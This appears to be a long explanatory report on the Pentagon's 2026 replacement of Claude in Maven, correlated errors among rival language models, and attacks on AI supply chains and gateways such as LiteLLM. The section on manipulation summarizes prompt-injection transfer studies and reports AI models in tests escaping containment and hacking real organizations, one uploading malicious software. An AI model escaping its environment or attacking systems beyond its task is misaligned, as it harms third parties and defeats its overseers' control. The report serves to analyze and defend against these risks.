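The range for Maven comes from two dates. If the military still relied on Claude in Maven in late May, replacing it took at least three months from Hegseth's order. Michael said on September 10 that Maven had moved "months ago", which suggests that it moved by the end of July.

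That was much faster than the 12 to 18 months that Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, had predicted for certifying a replacement system. Saunders may have had a new system in mind, whereas Maven already had approval and needed a new component. Officials may also have started some reviews before February or hurried them afterward. If they removed only needless waiting, the Pentagon can now change models faster at no extra risk, but if they cut back on tests, it may have reduced the risk of relying on one supplier while increasing the risk of software failure.

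Maven needed more than a new model because Palantir had used Claude Code to build many of its prompts and workflows. Pentagon testers found that models responded differently to the same request, and that they got better results by adjusting the wording for each. An agency that keeps two models ready therefore has to maintain two sets of prompts, and test both again whenever either model changes.

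The users had adapted to Claude as well. The defense official who described its use in the Iran campaign said that the military had spent hundreds of hours training the model, and that a command that had worked mostly with Claude would get better results from it than from a new model for that reason alone. This makes a fair comparison hard, because a test in a rival's first week may underrate the rival and overrate Claude, whose mistakes users have already learned to work around.

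Knowing a model's usual errors also helps users catch them. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, studies automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. She told Scientific American that she worried about a slightly higher risk of it early in the switch to a new model. Analysts who are used to checking for Claude's usual errors will keep looking for those while the new model makes different ones. The risk is greatest for users with the most elaborate workflows.

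The Pentagon has given no total cost for the replacement, but users' time alone would be a large part of it. If a quarter of Maven's roughly 80,000 users each spent five hours learning a new model, that would add up to 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. A department that introduces a second model before it needs one takes on much of the same work and expense, but it can schedule the change for a quiet month.

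### Were the new models as good?

The Pentagon began comparing replacements in early March. It had 25 heavy AI users across five regional commands try models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. A senior official told Bloomberg, whose article The Star carried in May, that some of the users had expected to prefer Claude. The official said the other models met less resistance than the department had feared, but would not give scores or rankings. The department might publish its final evaluation.

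People who use a tool every day will notice if it is slow or awkward, but they may not notice rare, serious errors. Suppose a model invents a fact in one of every 10,000 answers. If each of the 25 testers sent it 40 requests, there would be a 90 percent chance that none of them would see an invented fact. If all of Maven's users sent one request a day, they would get about eight invented facts daily. For targeting, the Pentagon would need to test each model on thousands of cases with known answers and count its errors. Officials may have done so in secret, but their public statements are mostly about what users liked.

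Michael's report in September that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT to Claude was also of this kind. Part of the improvement could be due to time, since he was comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with a product the department had been removing since February. Michael had also led the talks with Anthropic and had an incentive to call the change a success. In March an IT contractor complained to Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, but that is one person's experience with an earlier version.

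In a complaint from September, an official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not, for example, work inside an email inbox or let other software call on its models. Adding a fourth or fifth model to such a portal would not fix those limits.

### Was the move finished?

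On September 10 Michael estimated that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests, and the percentage could vary widely depending on which he meant. Maven, which had many users, had moved by then. The remaining tenth could have been a few forgotten programs or the systems that were hardest to change.

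On August 26, the Russian business news site BFM.ru had given the same percentage in *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, reporting that the department had already removed 90 percent of Anthropic's products. The repetition suggests that 90 percent was a round number. It does not prove that the migration stalled for two weeks, because one figure is for products and the other is for classified work.

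Toh and Mullins were still skeptical at the end of October. They wrote that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and "far from clear" that it had weaned itself off Anthropic's technology. But some of their evidence is old. They support their claim that the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems with links to two articles from March, when the work had barely begun. Their doubts about the replacement's quality are better founded, since the Pentagon had offered outsiders little beyond its own officials' praise. Neither their doubts nor Michael's forecast shows whether the last tenth moved on time.

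### A loss of supply that the government chose

The Pentagon lost Claude because the government ended its relationship with Anthropic, not because the company went bankrupt or withdrew from military work. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the model with two limits on its use. Officials knew roughly how difficult the break would be. Before it happened, one senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026) that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" and that Anthropic would be punished for forcing the Pentagon's hand.

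Michael traced his alarm about depending on Anthropic to January, after the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the operation. Anthropic called this a routine question, but Michael took it as a possible threat and wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a request in the next fight. Planning for this was reasonable, and the Pentagon would have needed a backup even if it had trusted Anthropic completely, but it ended up losing Claude because of its own order.

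This makes the episode a mild test of dependence on one supplier. The Pentagon had months of notice, could extend its own deadline and kept a working model throughout. A sudden failure would be harsher. The time users spend without a usable model is roughly

gap = T − N

where T is the time needed to prepare a substitute and N is the notice the buyer gets. If N is larger than T, there is no gap. Maven needed perhaps four months and had six, so its users could keep working. If testers had found a dangerous flaw in Claude on the first day of the war and had to switch it off, N would have been zero. Analysts would have had to do without for four months or use a replacement that nobody had checked.

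Extra suppliers protect users by reducing T, but signing a contract does little to reduce it. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Hegseth's order, but Maven was still using Claude in late May, so nearly all the delay came after the signature. The eight agreements of May 1 will shorten the next change only as far as the companies' models have since been approved, connected and tested for the same tasks. Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon did not announce when the models would be available or what, if anything, it was paying for them.

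One of the eight, Reflection, was a lesser-known startup that had raised $2 billion the previous October. Its backers include 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, according to ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*. This tie gives auditors another reason to ask how Reflection's models performed, though it does not show that the company won its agreement unfairly.

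### Chasing the best model

Michael's best argument for having several suppliers is that any single model can fall behind, which is true however Anthropic behaves. In May he predicted that rivals would release models with abilities similar to Anthropic's best every month or two. In September he said that the lead in the industry changes every month or perhaps every week.

He is probably right about the danger, but the pace he describes also limits what switching can achieve. If changing models takes four months and the lead changes every two, a department that starts moving to the current leader will finish after another model has overtaken it. The department would do better to keep two or three good models connected and send each task to whichever does it best. Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive, described a similar plan when he said the Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model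 providers". Oracle sells the cloud services such an arrangement requires, so Waldron knew about the plan but also had an interest in it.

The department also does not always need the best model. A slightly weaker model that analysts know well may be safer for reading intelligence reports than a stronger one they have just started using. If the department changes models often, its users will always be in the early period that worries Kahn.

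### Palantir stayed

Maven has lost two major AI suppliers. Google chose to leave in 2018, and the government dropped Anthropic in 2026. Palantir took over Google's contract and later replaced Anthropic's model, Claude. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion, at least five times the ceiling on Anthropic's 2025 award.

Palantir probably sped up the change, since its engineers already knew which parts of Maven depended on Claude. But the Pentagon will need Palantir again for the next change.

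Toh and Mullins think the deeper dependence is on data. Maven holds information from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and the tools that turn that information into target recommendations. Even if the Pentagon signed with twenty AI developers, it would still have to reach the information through Palantir's platform. Toh and Mullins also mention cases in which the military relies so heavily on one vendor that it has little freedom to switch to a more effective or more secure platform.

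Replacing Palantir would be a much larger job than replacing Claude, because the military would have to move the data, rebuild the connections and retrain all of Maven's users at once. Toh and Mullins propose that the government instead develop and maintain more of this infrastructure itself, beginning with the data systems. They concede that this would be less efficient at first and that the government would have to pay for the expertise. The government would still buy commercial models but would depend less on an outside company to connect them.

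## Do AI models from different companies fail at the same time?

The Pentagon spent months in 2026 preparing substitutes for Claude after its dispute with Anthropic. Even a well-tested substitute may fail at the same time as the model it replaces, which would make it useless as a backup.

How likely models from different companies are to fail at the same time depends on the kind of failure. A service can go down, a model can give a wrong answer, or a model can do something harmful, either on its own or because an attacker has manipulated it. Two models that run in different data centers may rarely go down together, yet still make the same mistakes because their developers trained them on much the same text. An agency therefore has to check whether its models fail independently for each kind of failure.

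### Why a third supplier may add so little

A formula extends the earlier example of two models on one cloud host to any common cause. Suppose each of two suppliers fails with probability p, and a share b of those failures has a common cause that takes out both. The remaining failures happen separately. The chance that both suppliers fail at once is then about

bp + ((1 − b)p)²

If p is 1 percent, as it was there, both fail 0.01 percent of the time when they share no causes of failure, and about 0.11 percent, eleven times as often, when 10 percent of failures have a common cause. For three suppliers the last term is cubed instead of squared:

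| Share of failures with a common cause | One supplier | Two suppliers | Three suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.503% | 0.500% |

If a common cause accounts for 10 percent of each supplier's downtime, users would go without service for about 88 hours a year with one supplier, 9.5 hours with two and 8.8 hours with three. Adding the third supplier reduces downtime by only about 42 minutes a year. Nearly all the remaining downtime comes from the common cause, so the agency would gain more by removing it, for instance by moving one of the models to another cloud.

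An agency can estimate b for outages from its own records. If its main service was down for 100 hours last year and the backup was also down for 12 of those hours, b is about 11 percent. Estimating b for wrong answers is harder because someone has to know the correct answers.

### Outages and shared infrastructure

Shared cloud companies are the most obvious reason AI models from different developers might fail at the same time. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 affected OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as police departments, schools and governments. An agency that bought from both developers as a precaution could have had trouble with both that day. The year's major cloud outages came mainly from software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, and less from cyberattacks.

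Two months earlier, on September 3, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail together. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*, Schoon (2026) reported that the services appeared to recover later that morning.

If three services were each down 1 percent of the time, at random, all three would be down together for about half a minute a year. A longer overlap therefore suggests a connection. But the companies identified no common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* left open whether the failures were a coincidence or resulted from a hidden shared dependency. One outage may also lead to another, because users who lose one service rush to its rivals and may overload them. A government that counts on a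 backup supplier needs to know that the supplier has reserved enough capacity for it.

ChatGPT and Grok had joined the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal only three days before. Government versions usually run on separate servers, so a failure of the public services doesn't mean the portal failed too.

A flaw in a widely used chip, or in the software that controls it, could also affect several developers at once, and a chip shortage could limit all of them. Google designs its own AI chips, so Gemini is less exposed than many rivals to a problem with NVIDIA's.

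### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Long before chatbots, engineers asked whether separately made software fails independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. This method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran every version on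 a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed together on two tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 126 tests.

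Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so a common teacher or classroom did not explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and cause different people to make the same error. They also thought that ordinary testing might catch the unusual mistakes and miss the shared ones.

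The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers who wrote versions of it had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that using several versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was pointless.

AI has made the method cheap enough to try again. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students and found that combining versions was, on average, more reliable than using one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote among three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a test by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models brought less than half the improvement expected if the models failed independently.

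### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers testing for shared faults have to look at the models' mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of test results to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the first collection, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In the second, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, and the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

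Having different developers helped only a little. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points in one collection and 7 in the other. Most of the agreement remained when the companies differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, so a buyer could easily have taken them for independent suppliers.

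Counting only the mistakes is one way to correct for accuracy. Another is to compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they will match on 82 percent. The correction is

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

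If the two models actually agree on 91 percent of questions, k is 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

This version counts two different wrong answers as a match, since both models failed. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined it to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for how much probability a model gives each option. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

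Goel and colleagues also had models grade each other's written answers. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers corrected for accuracy. An agency that uses one company's model to check another's may therefore get a favorable report because the two models make similar mistakes.

### Hard questions or shared habits?

Models could also fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) used test data like that in the 2025 studies and added an estimate of each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement then disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper and the one that found the 60 percent agreement rate.

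But the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, those too looked almost independent, because the method counted any question they all missed as hard. The similarity reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. If all leading models share a weakness, the method may count that as difficulty too. The researchers could not tell whether their data reflected a shared weakness or questions that were really hard.

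Two other studies from 2026 measured difficulty without relying on the models being tested. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli used their disagreement to measure its difficulty. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Difficulty explained only 7 to 14 percent of the gap between the accuracy of the models voting together and the accuracy independent voters would have achieved. The right answer was whatever the majority of the hundred people chose, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable minority readings.

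The other study is more relevant to the Pentagon because it tested recent models from companies the Pentagon has dealt with. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers to a question was better. Each model was right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 pairs, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pairs. The correlation among these leading models hardly changed after correcting for how hard weaker models found each pair.

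Difficulty could still explain more than these studies found, because the questions that are hard for the best models may not be the ones that are hard for people or weaker models. But when two models are wrong together, a user can't rely on either to correct the other, whatever the reason. Knight and Leveson wrote of their programs that operationally "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". The reason does matter when choosing a remedy. If a question is hard for any machine, the agency needs a human expert or better information. If the models learned the same mistake in training, a model with a different training history might get the answer right.

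### Are the best models more alike?

Two studies, one by Kim and colleagues and one by Goel and colleagues, found that more accurate models made more similar errors, and the results for the three leading models in 2026 fit that pattern. Hossain and colleagues also found that leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three versions of Google's Gemini, so on that task errors were no more independent between companies than within one.

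The usual way to express this loss is as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is now the number of models and r is the average correlation of their errors. Kohli's nine models, with a correlation of 0.39, were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The three leading models in the other study were worth 1.4. However many models with that correlation an agency added, it would never get more than 1.8, because the formula approaches 1/r.

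Shared errors also appear in forecasting, which intelligence agencies do often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is normal because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong, but among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

The evidence is mixed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs by different AI models tended to fail on the same inputs, but that the failures of stronger models were more distinct than those of weaker ones. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on 62 tasks. The two best, Claude and Gemini, made almost unrelated errors, with a correlation of 0.12, while a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. Sixty-two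 tasks is a small sample, but the result is far from what the larger studies suggest.

The trend is therefore well supported for multiple-choice questions and for judging other models' answers, but doubtful for programming. An agency can't assume that two models that fail independently on one task will do so on another.

A more unusual second model is not always a better one, either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how 15 models from five families judged true and false claims, reading the judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading the activity it rose slightly. Their formula explains why:

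chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates. A less similar model reduces r, but if it is also less accurate, the rest of the formula grows.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of b for wrong answers. If two models each have an error rate of 8 percent and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, like those of the three leading models, both are wrong about 4.8 percent of the time. This makes b, the common share, nearly 60 percent, compared with 10 percent in the earlier example.

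### When every model is wrong

Even these figures for pairs can make a large group of models look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested up to 67 models from 21 providers and counted the questions that all of them got wrong.

| Task | Questions every model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, open answers | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Programming | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
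| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 |
| Graduate-level science, without the answer options | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |

Voting among these models, or choosing one of them, could not have produced a right answer to the questions they all missed. In mathematics, a prediction based on how often pairs of models failed together put the share of questions they all missed at about 2 percent, less than half the true rate. An agency that wants to know how often all its models fail together has to count those cases directly.

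The science results are especially useful because the same 79 questions were used in both formats. At least one model always picked the right answer when there were options to choose from, perhaps sometimes by luck. When the models had to write an answer, they all failed on the same one in eight questions. Government users mostly ask for written answers, so multiple-choice tests may overstate how much protection several models provide. The counts are small, however, and the true rate of shared failure on written science questions could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 22 percent.

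Picking out the right answer is also hard, even when one of the models gives it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of its questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so the mistaken models often outvoted the correct one.

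A gateway that sends each question to the most suitable model faces a similar difficulty. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing a model, and none did much better than always using the best one. One method, an AI model that had information about the others' strengths, sent every question to the same model.

### What rival models have in common

Developers train their models on many of the same books, websites and programs, use similar methods to make them helpful, and test them on the same public benchmarks. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit in which Kuai and colleagues traced related errors in different model families to shared training data, similar methods for shaping behavior, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

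*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that weaknesses in a large model can spread unnoticed to every model distilled from it. If a rival secretly distilled a leading model, a buyer of both models might never learn that they were related.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models may come to process information in similar ways even when different companies develop them separately. For this reason, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats a difference in supplier as weak evidence that models fail independently, and recommends remeasuring the correlation between their failures whenever a supplier updates a model.

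Models from different developers can also fail together because the government gives them the same faulty data or instructions. If a military database lists a hospital as a warehouse, every model that relies on it may repeat the error. An agency that sends a badly written instruction to all its models may likewise get the same mistake from each. Buying another model doesn't correct the database or the instruction, although a model that flags odd data might expose an error.

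### Manipulation and harmful behavior

An attacker can sometimes take control of a model by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it reads, which is called prompt injection. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often attacks that succeeded against one model also succeeded against others. Attacks that worked on GPT-5, the most resistant model tested, also worked on the other models 82.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 percent for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less resistant model.

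A second model's value therefore depends on how well it resists attacks compared with the first. If an attack gets past an agency's most resistant model, switching to a less resistant one will probably not stop it. An agency gains more from a backup that resists attacks better than its main model does.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyzes a large public competition, found one group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across nine models. The most transferable types of attack succeeded against other models only about 30 percent of the time, but most of the attacks in that comparison came from less resistant models. In both studies, some attacks transferred easily between different companies' models and many didn't.

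Models can also cause harm without an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations (Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). Meta confirmed a similar case in August (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), as did Google in September (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026). Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked real people and organizations in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (Muncaster, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, 2026).

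The outcomes were similar, but the causes were partly different. In Anthropic's tests, the models had instructions to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that someone had left the internet connection open by mistake and that the models carried on against real targets. One of them uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic called this a failure of containment, according to *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026). OpenAI's models, by contrast, had escaped from their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

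The disclosures also came closer together than the incidents themselves. Anthropic looked for incidents because of OpenAI's announcement, and the earliest it found dated from April. Three incidents in 141,000 runs don't give a useful rate either, because a model in a properly sealed test has no chance to reach a real target.

Nobody has measured whether these models misbehave on the same occasions. But an agency that dropped one company's model over such an incident would have found that the company's main rivals had similar incidents. Switching suppliers gives little protection when several companies train their models to pursue a goal persistently and testers give those models similar tasks. Restricting what any model can reach on the network would protect the agency whichever company's model it used.

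### What a second model can still do

Partial independence still helps, especially against outages. In the example above, a second supplier reduced the time without service from 88 hours a year to 9.5, even with a tenth of failures in common. A second supplier also protects an agency when one developer goes bankrupt, leaves the market or falls out with the government, because that developer's rivals will usually keep operating.

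A second model is also useful when only one model has a fault. The software change that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler did not alter ChatGPT or Claude. Someone who secretly tampered with one company's training would not affect a rival's model either, unless the rival had trained on the tampered model's outputs. Such faults can stay hidden for a long time, and a difference between the two models' behavior may be the first sign of one.

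For everyday errors the benefit is smaller, even when someone compares the answers. Suppose two models like the leading ones that Hossain and colleagues tested each judged the same 1,000 cases. Each would be wrong about 80 times, and they would share about 48 of those errors. They would disagree on about 64 cases, and the first model would be wrong in half of them. A reviewer could therefore catch about 32 of the first model's 80 errors by checking 64 cases instead of 1,000. The other 48 would pass unnoticed because both models would give the same wrong answer.

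## Does each added supplier create more ways to be attacked?

A backup model can take over intelligence work only if it has access to the same intelligence. Each company that handles the data is another place a spy could steal it from, so adding suppliers can make a service more reliable while also increasing the risk that its secrets are stolen.

### One leak is enough

A service with several interchangeable suppliers keeps running as long as one of them works. A secret that all of them hold gets out as soon as one of them leaks it. If each of n suppliers has a probability q of suffering a breach in a given year, and the breaches happen independently, the chance of at least one leak is

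1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Here 1 − q is the chance that one supplier gets through the year without a breach, and (1 − q)ⁿ is the chance that they all do. Suppose q is 2 percent. A spy has to defeat only one supplier, so the chance of a leak is 2 percent with one supplier, about 4 percent with two and about 15 percent with eight. A saboteur trying to cut off the service would have to defeat every supplier, and the chance that all eight suffer breaches in the same year is about 1 in 39 trillion.

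Suppliers are not equally secure, and a spy will look for the weakest. If two careful suppliers each have a 1 percent risk of being breached, the risk that at least one is breached is about 2 percent. Adding a third with a 10 percent risk raises that to almost 12 percent. An agency may therefore gain more by choosing its suppliers strictly than by limiting their number.

Breaches also aren't independent, since rival companies often use the same tools and contractors. Using b again for the share of failures with a common cause, the chance of at least one leak becomes

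1 − (1 − bq)(1 − (1 − b)q)ⁿ

If half of each supplier's 2 percent risk comes from a common cause, the chance of a leak among eight suppliers falls from 15 percent to about 9 percent, because the breaches fall in fewer years. But a common cause also makes backups less useful, and when it occurs, it exposes everything that all eight suppliers hold. That is no worse than a single leak if they all hold the same secret, but much worse if the government has given each of them a different one.

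### What each supplier brings with it

The formula also assumes that every supplier holds the same secret, but the eight companies that signed with the Pentagon in May 2026 do not. A chip company such as NVIDIA, for example, may never handle a soldier's prompts. Suppliers to a government network hold copies of some of the same secrets, but they also bring new secrets or new ways for attackers to get in.

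| What a supplier adds | What could go wrong | Does it copy an existing secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learned in training | A thief could run the model privately and look for weaknesses | No, each developer's weights are different |
| Prompts and records | They reveal what the government knows and plans | Yes, if several suppliers handle the same work |
| Cleared staff | A spy or a careless employee could pass on secrets | Yes, if their staff see the same material |
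| Update channel | An attacker could hide malicious code in a new version | No, but it opens another route into the network |
| Subcontractors | A break-in at a small firm could lead to a large one | Sometimes, since rivals often share them |

A break-in at an AI developer can expose a customer's prompts only if the developer can see them. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so a break-in there would not have revealed them. Monitoring like OpenAI's usually requires some access to prompts, so a safeguard against misuse can also increase the risk from spies.

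The risks from updates are harder to contain. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of a model before approving it, but models also depend on ordinary software that changes far more often. In the commentary *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, technology adviser Mark Neely (2026) warns that purchasing checks designed for large suppliers can miss a danger introduced by a routine update to a small component.

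### A gateway holds the keys to every model

With a gateway, an agency doesn't have to build a separate connection to each model. USAi, the GSA's service for federal agencies, offers "a stable, single point of access to a variety of AI models", including models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It is meant to keep agencies from becoming locked into one provider. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil is a similar but larger portal, with almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

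If every request passes through a gateway, an intruder there may be able to read what users send to all the models and perhaps change the answers. A gateway also usually stores the access keys for each supplier's service. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* explains that this is why attackers value such software. A gateway has security advantages too, because without one, every application needs its own keys and security staff have to watch many connections instead of one.

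In 2026 attackers twice planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives programmers access to hundreds of models. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the first attack to a March 19 compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM scanned its code with Trivy, and its build system installed the compromised version automatically. On March 24 the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python software. The hidden code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, and sent them to the attackers. Three days later malicious versions of software from another company, Telnyx, appeared on PyPI.

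Accounts of the damage vary. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, while a British health service alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, gives times almost three hours apart. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) takes its headline figure from the security company CloudSEK, which cautioned that it had reconstructed who was exposed and that the number needed verification by others.

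LiteLLM then rebuilt its release system with stronger checks, but a second attack succeeded in October. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describe it for the company:

1. In May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file and noted that they had to revoke the key, but never did.
2. On October 10 an intruder used the key to get into the tool, and found a token there that gave control of all the company's code.
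3. The intruder stole more credentials, including those of two engineers, and searched mainly for keys to AI models.
4. Releasing a new version normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week so that any two engineers could approve a release. The intruder requested the release as one engineer and approved it as the other.
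5. On October 21 LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published the malicious version.

A customer who checked the signature would probably have found it valid. In March, customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made package had been safe, but this time that package also contained the malicious code. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that people and automated systems downloaded the release about 49,000 times from PyPI in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. This fits "LLMjacking", in which thieves run AI services at the victim's expense. By October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach from the release.

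None of these accounts lists a government gateway among the victims. LiteLLM says the October attack did not affect customers of its private enterprise version, and the malicious code would have had trouble sending stolen data out of a network cut off from the internet. The two attacks are better evidence of how intruders get into gateways than of how often they get into well-guarded ones.

Gateways can also fail without an attacker. LiteLLM's incident reports describe one bug that copied users' access keys into logs that administrators could read. Another bug appeared in September, when a customer's AI provider kept failing while a database the gateway relied on was unreachable. The gateway is supposed to help customers through a supplier's failure, so it kept retrying. Its record of the failed attempts roughly doubled in size with each retry until the servers ran out of memory and the whole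 platform went down.

### The danger of a single supplier

Buying from one company avoids these extra routes, but it can allow a single security failure to expose a large amount of information. In May 2023, hackers linked to China began using a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials. They broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China.

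The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how one key could do this. The Board, a group of officials and private experts, investigated major cyberattacks for the government. Microsoft's login system issues tokens that prove a user has signed in, and it signs them with a secret key, so anyone with the key can forge them. The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government accounts as well. The hackers could therefore get into essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's email service, anywhere in the world. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in 2021 but put it off.

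The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft, because the department's staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium license. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that other cloud providers had security controls Microsoft lacked.

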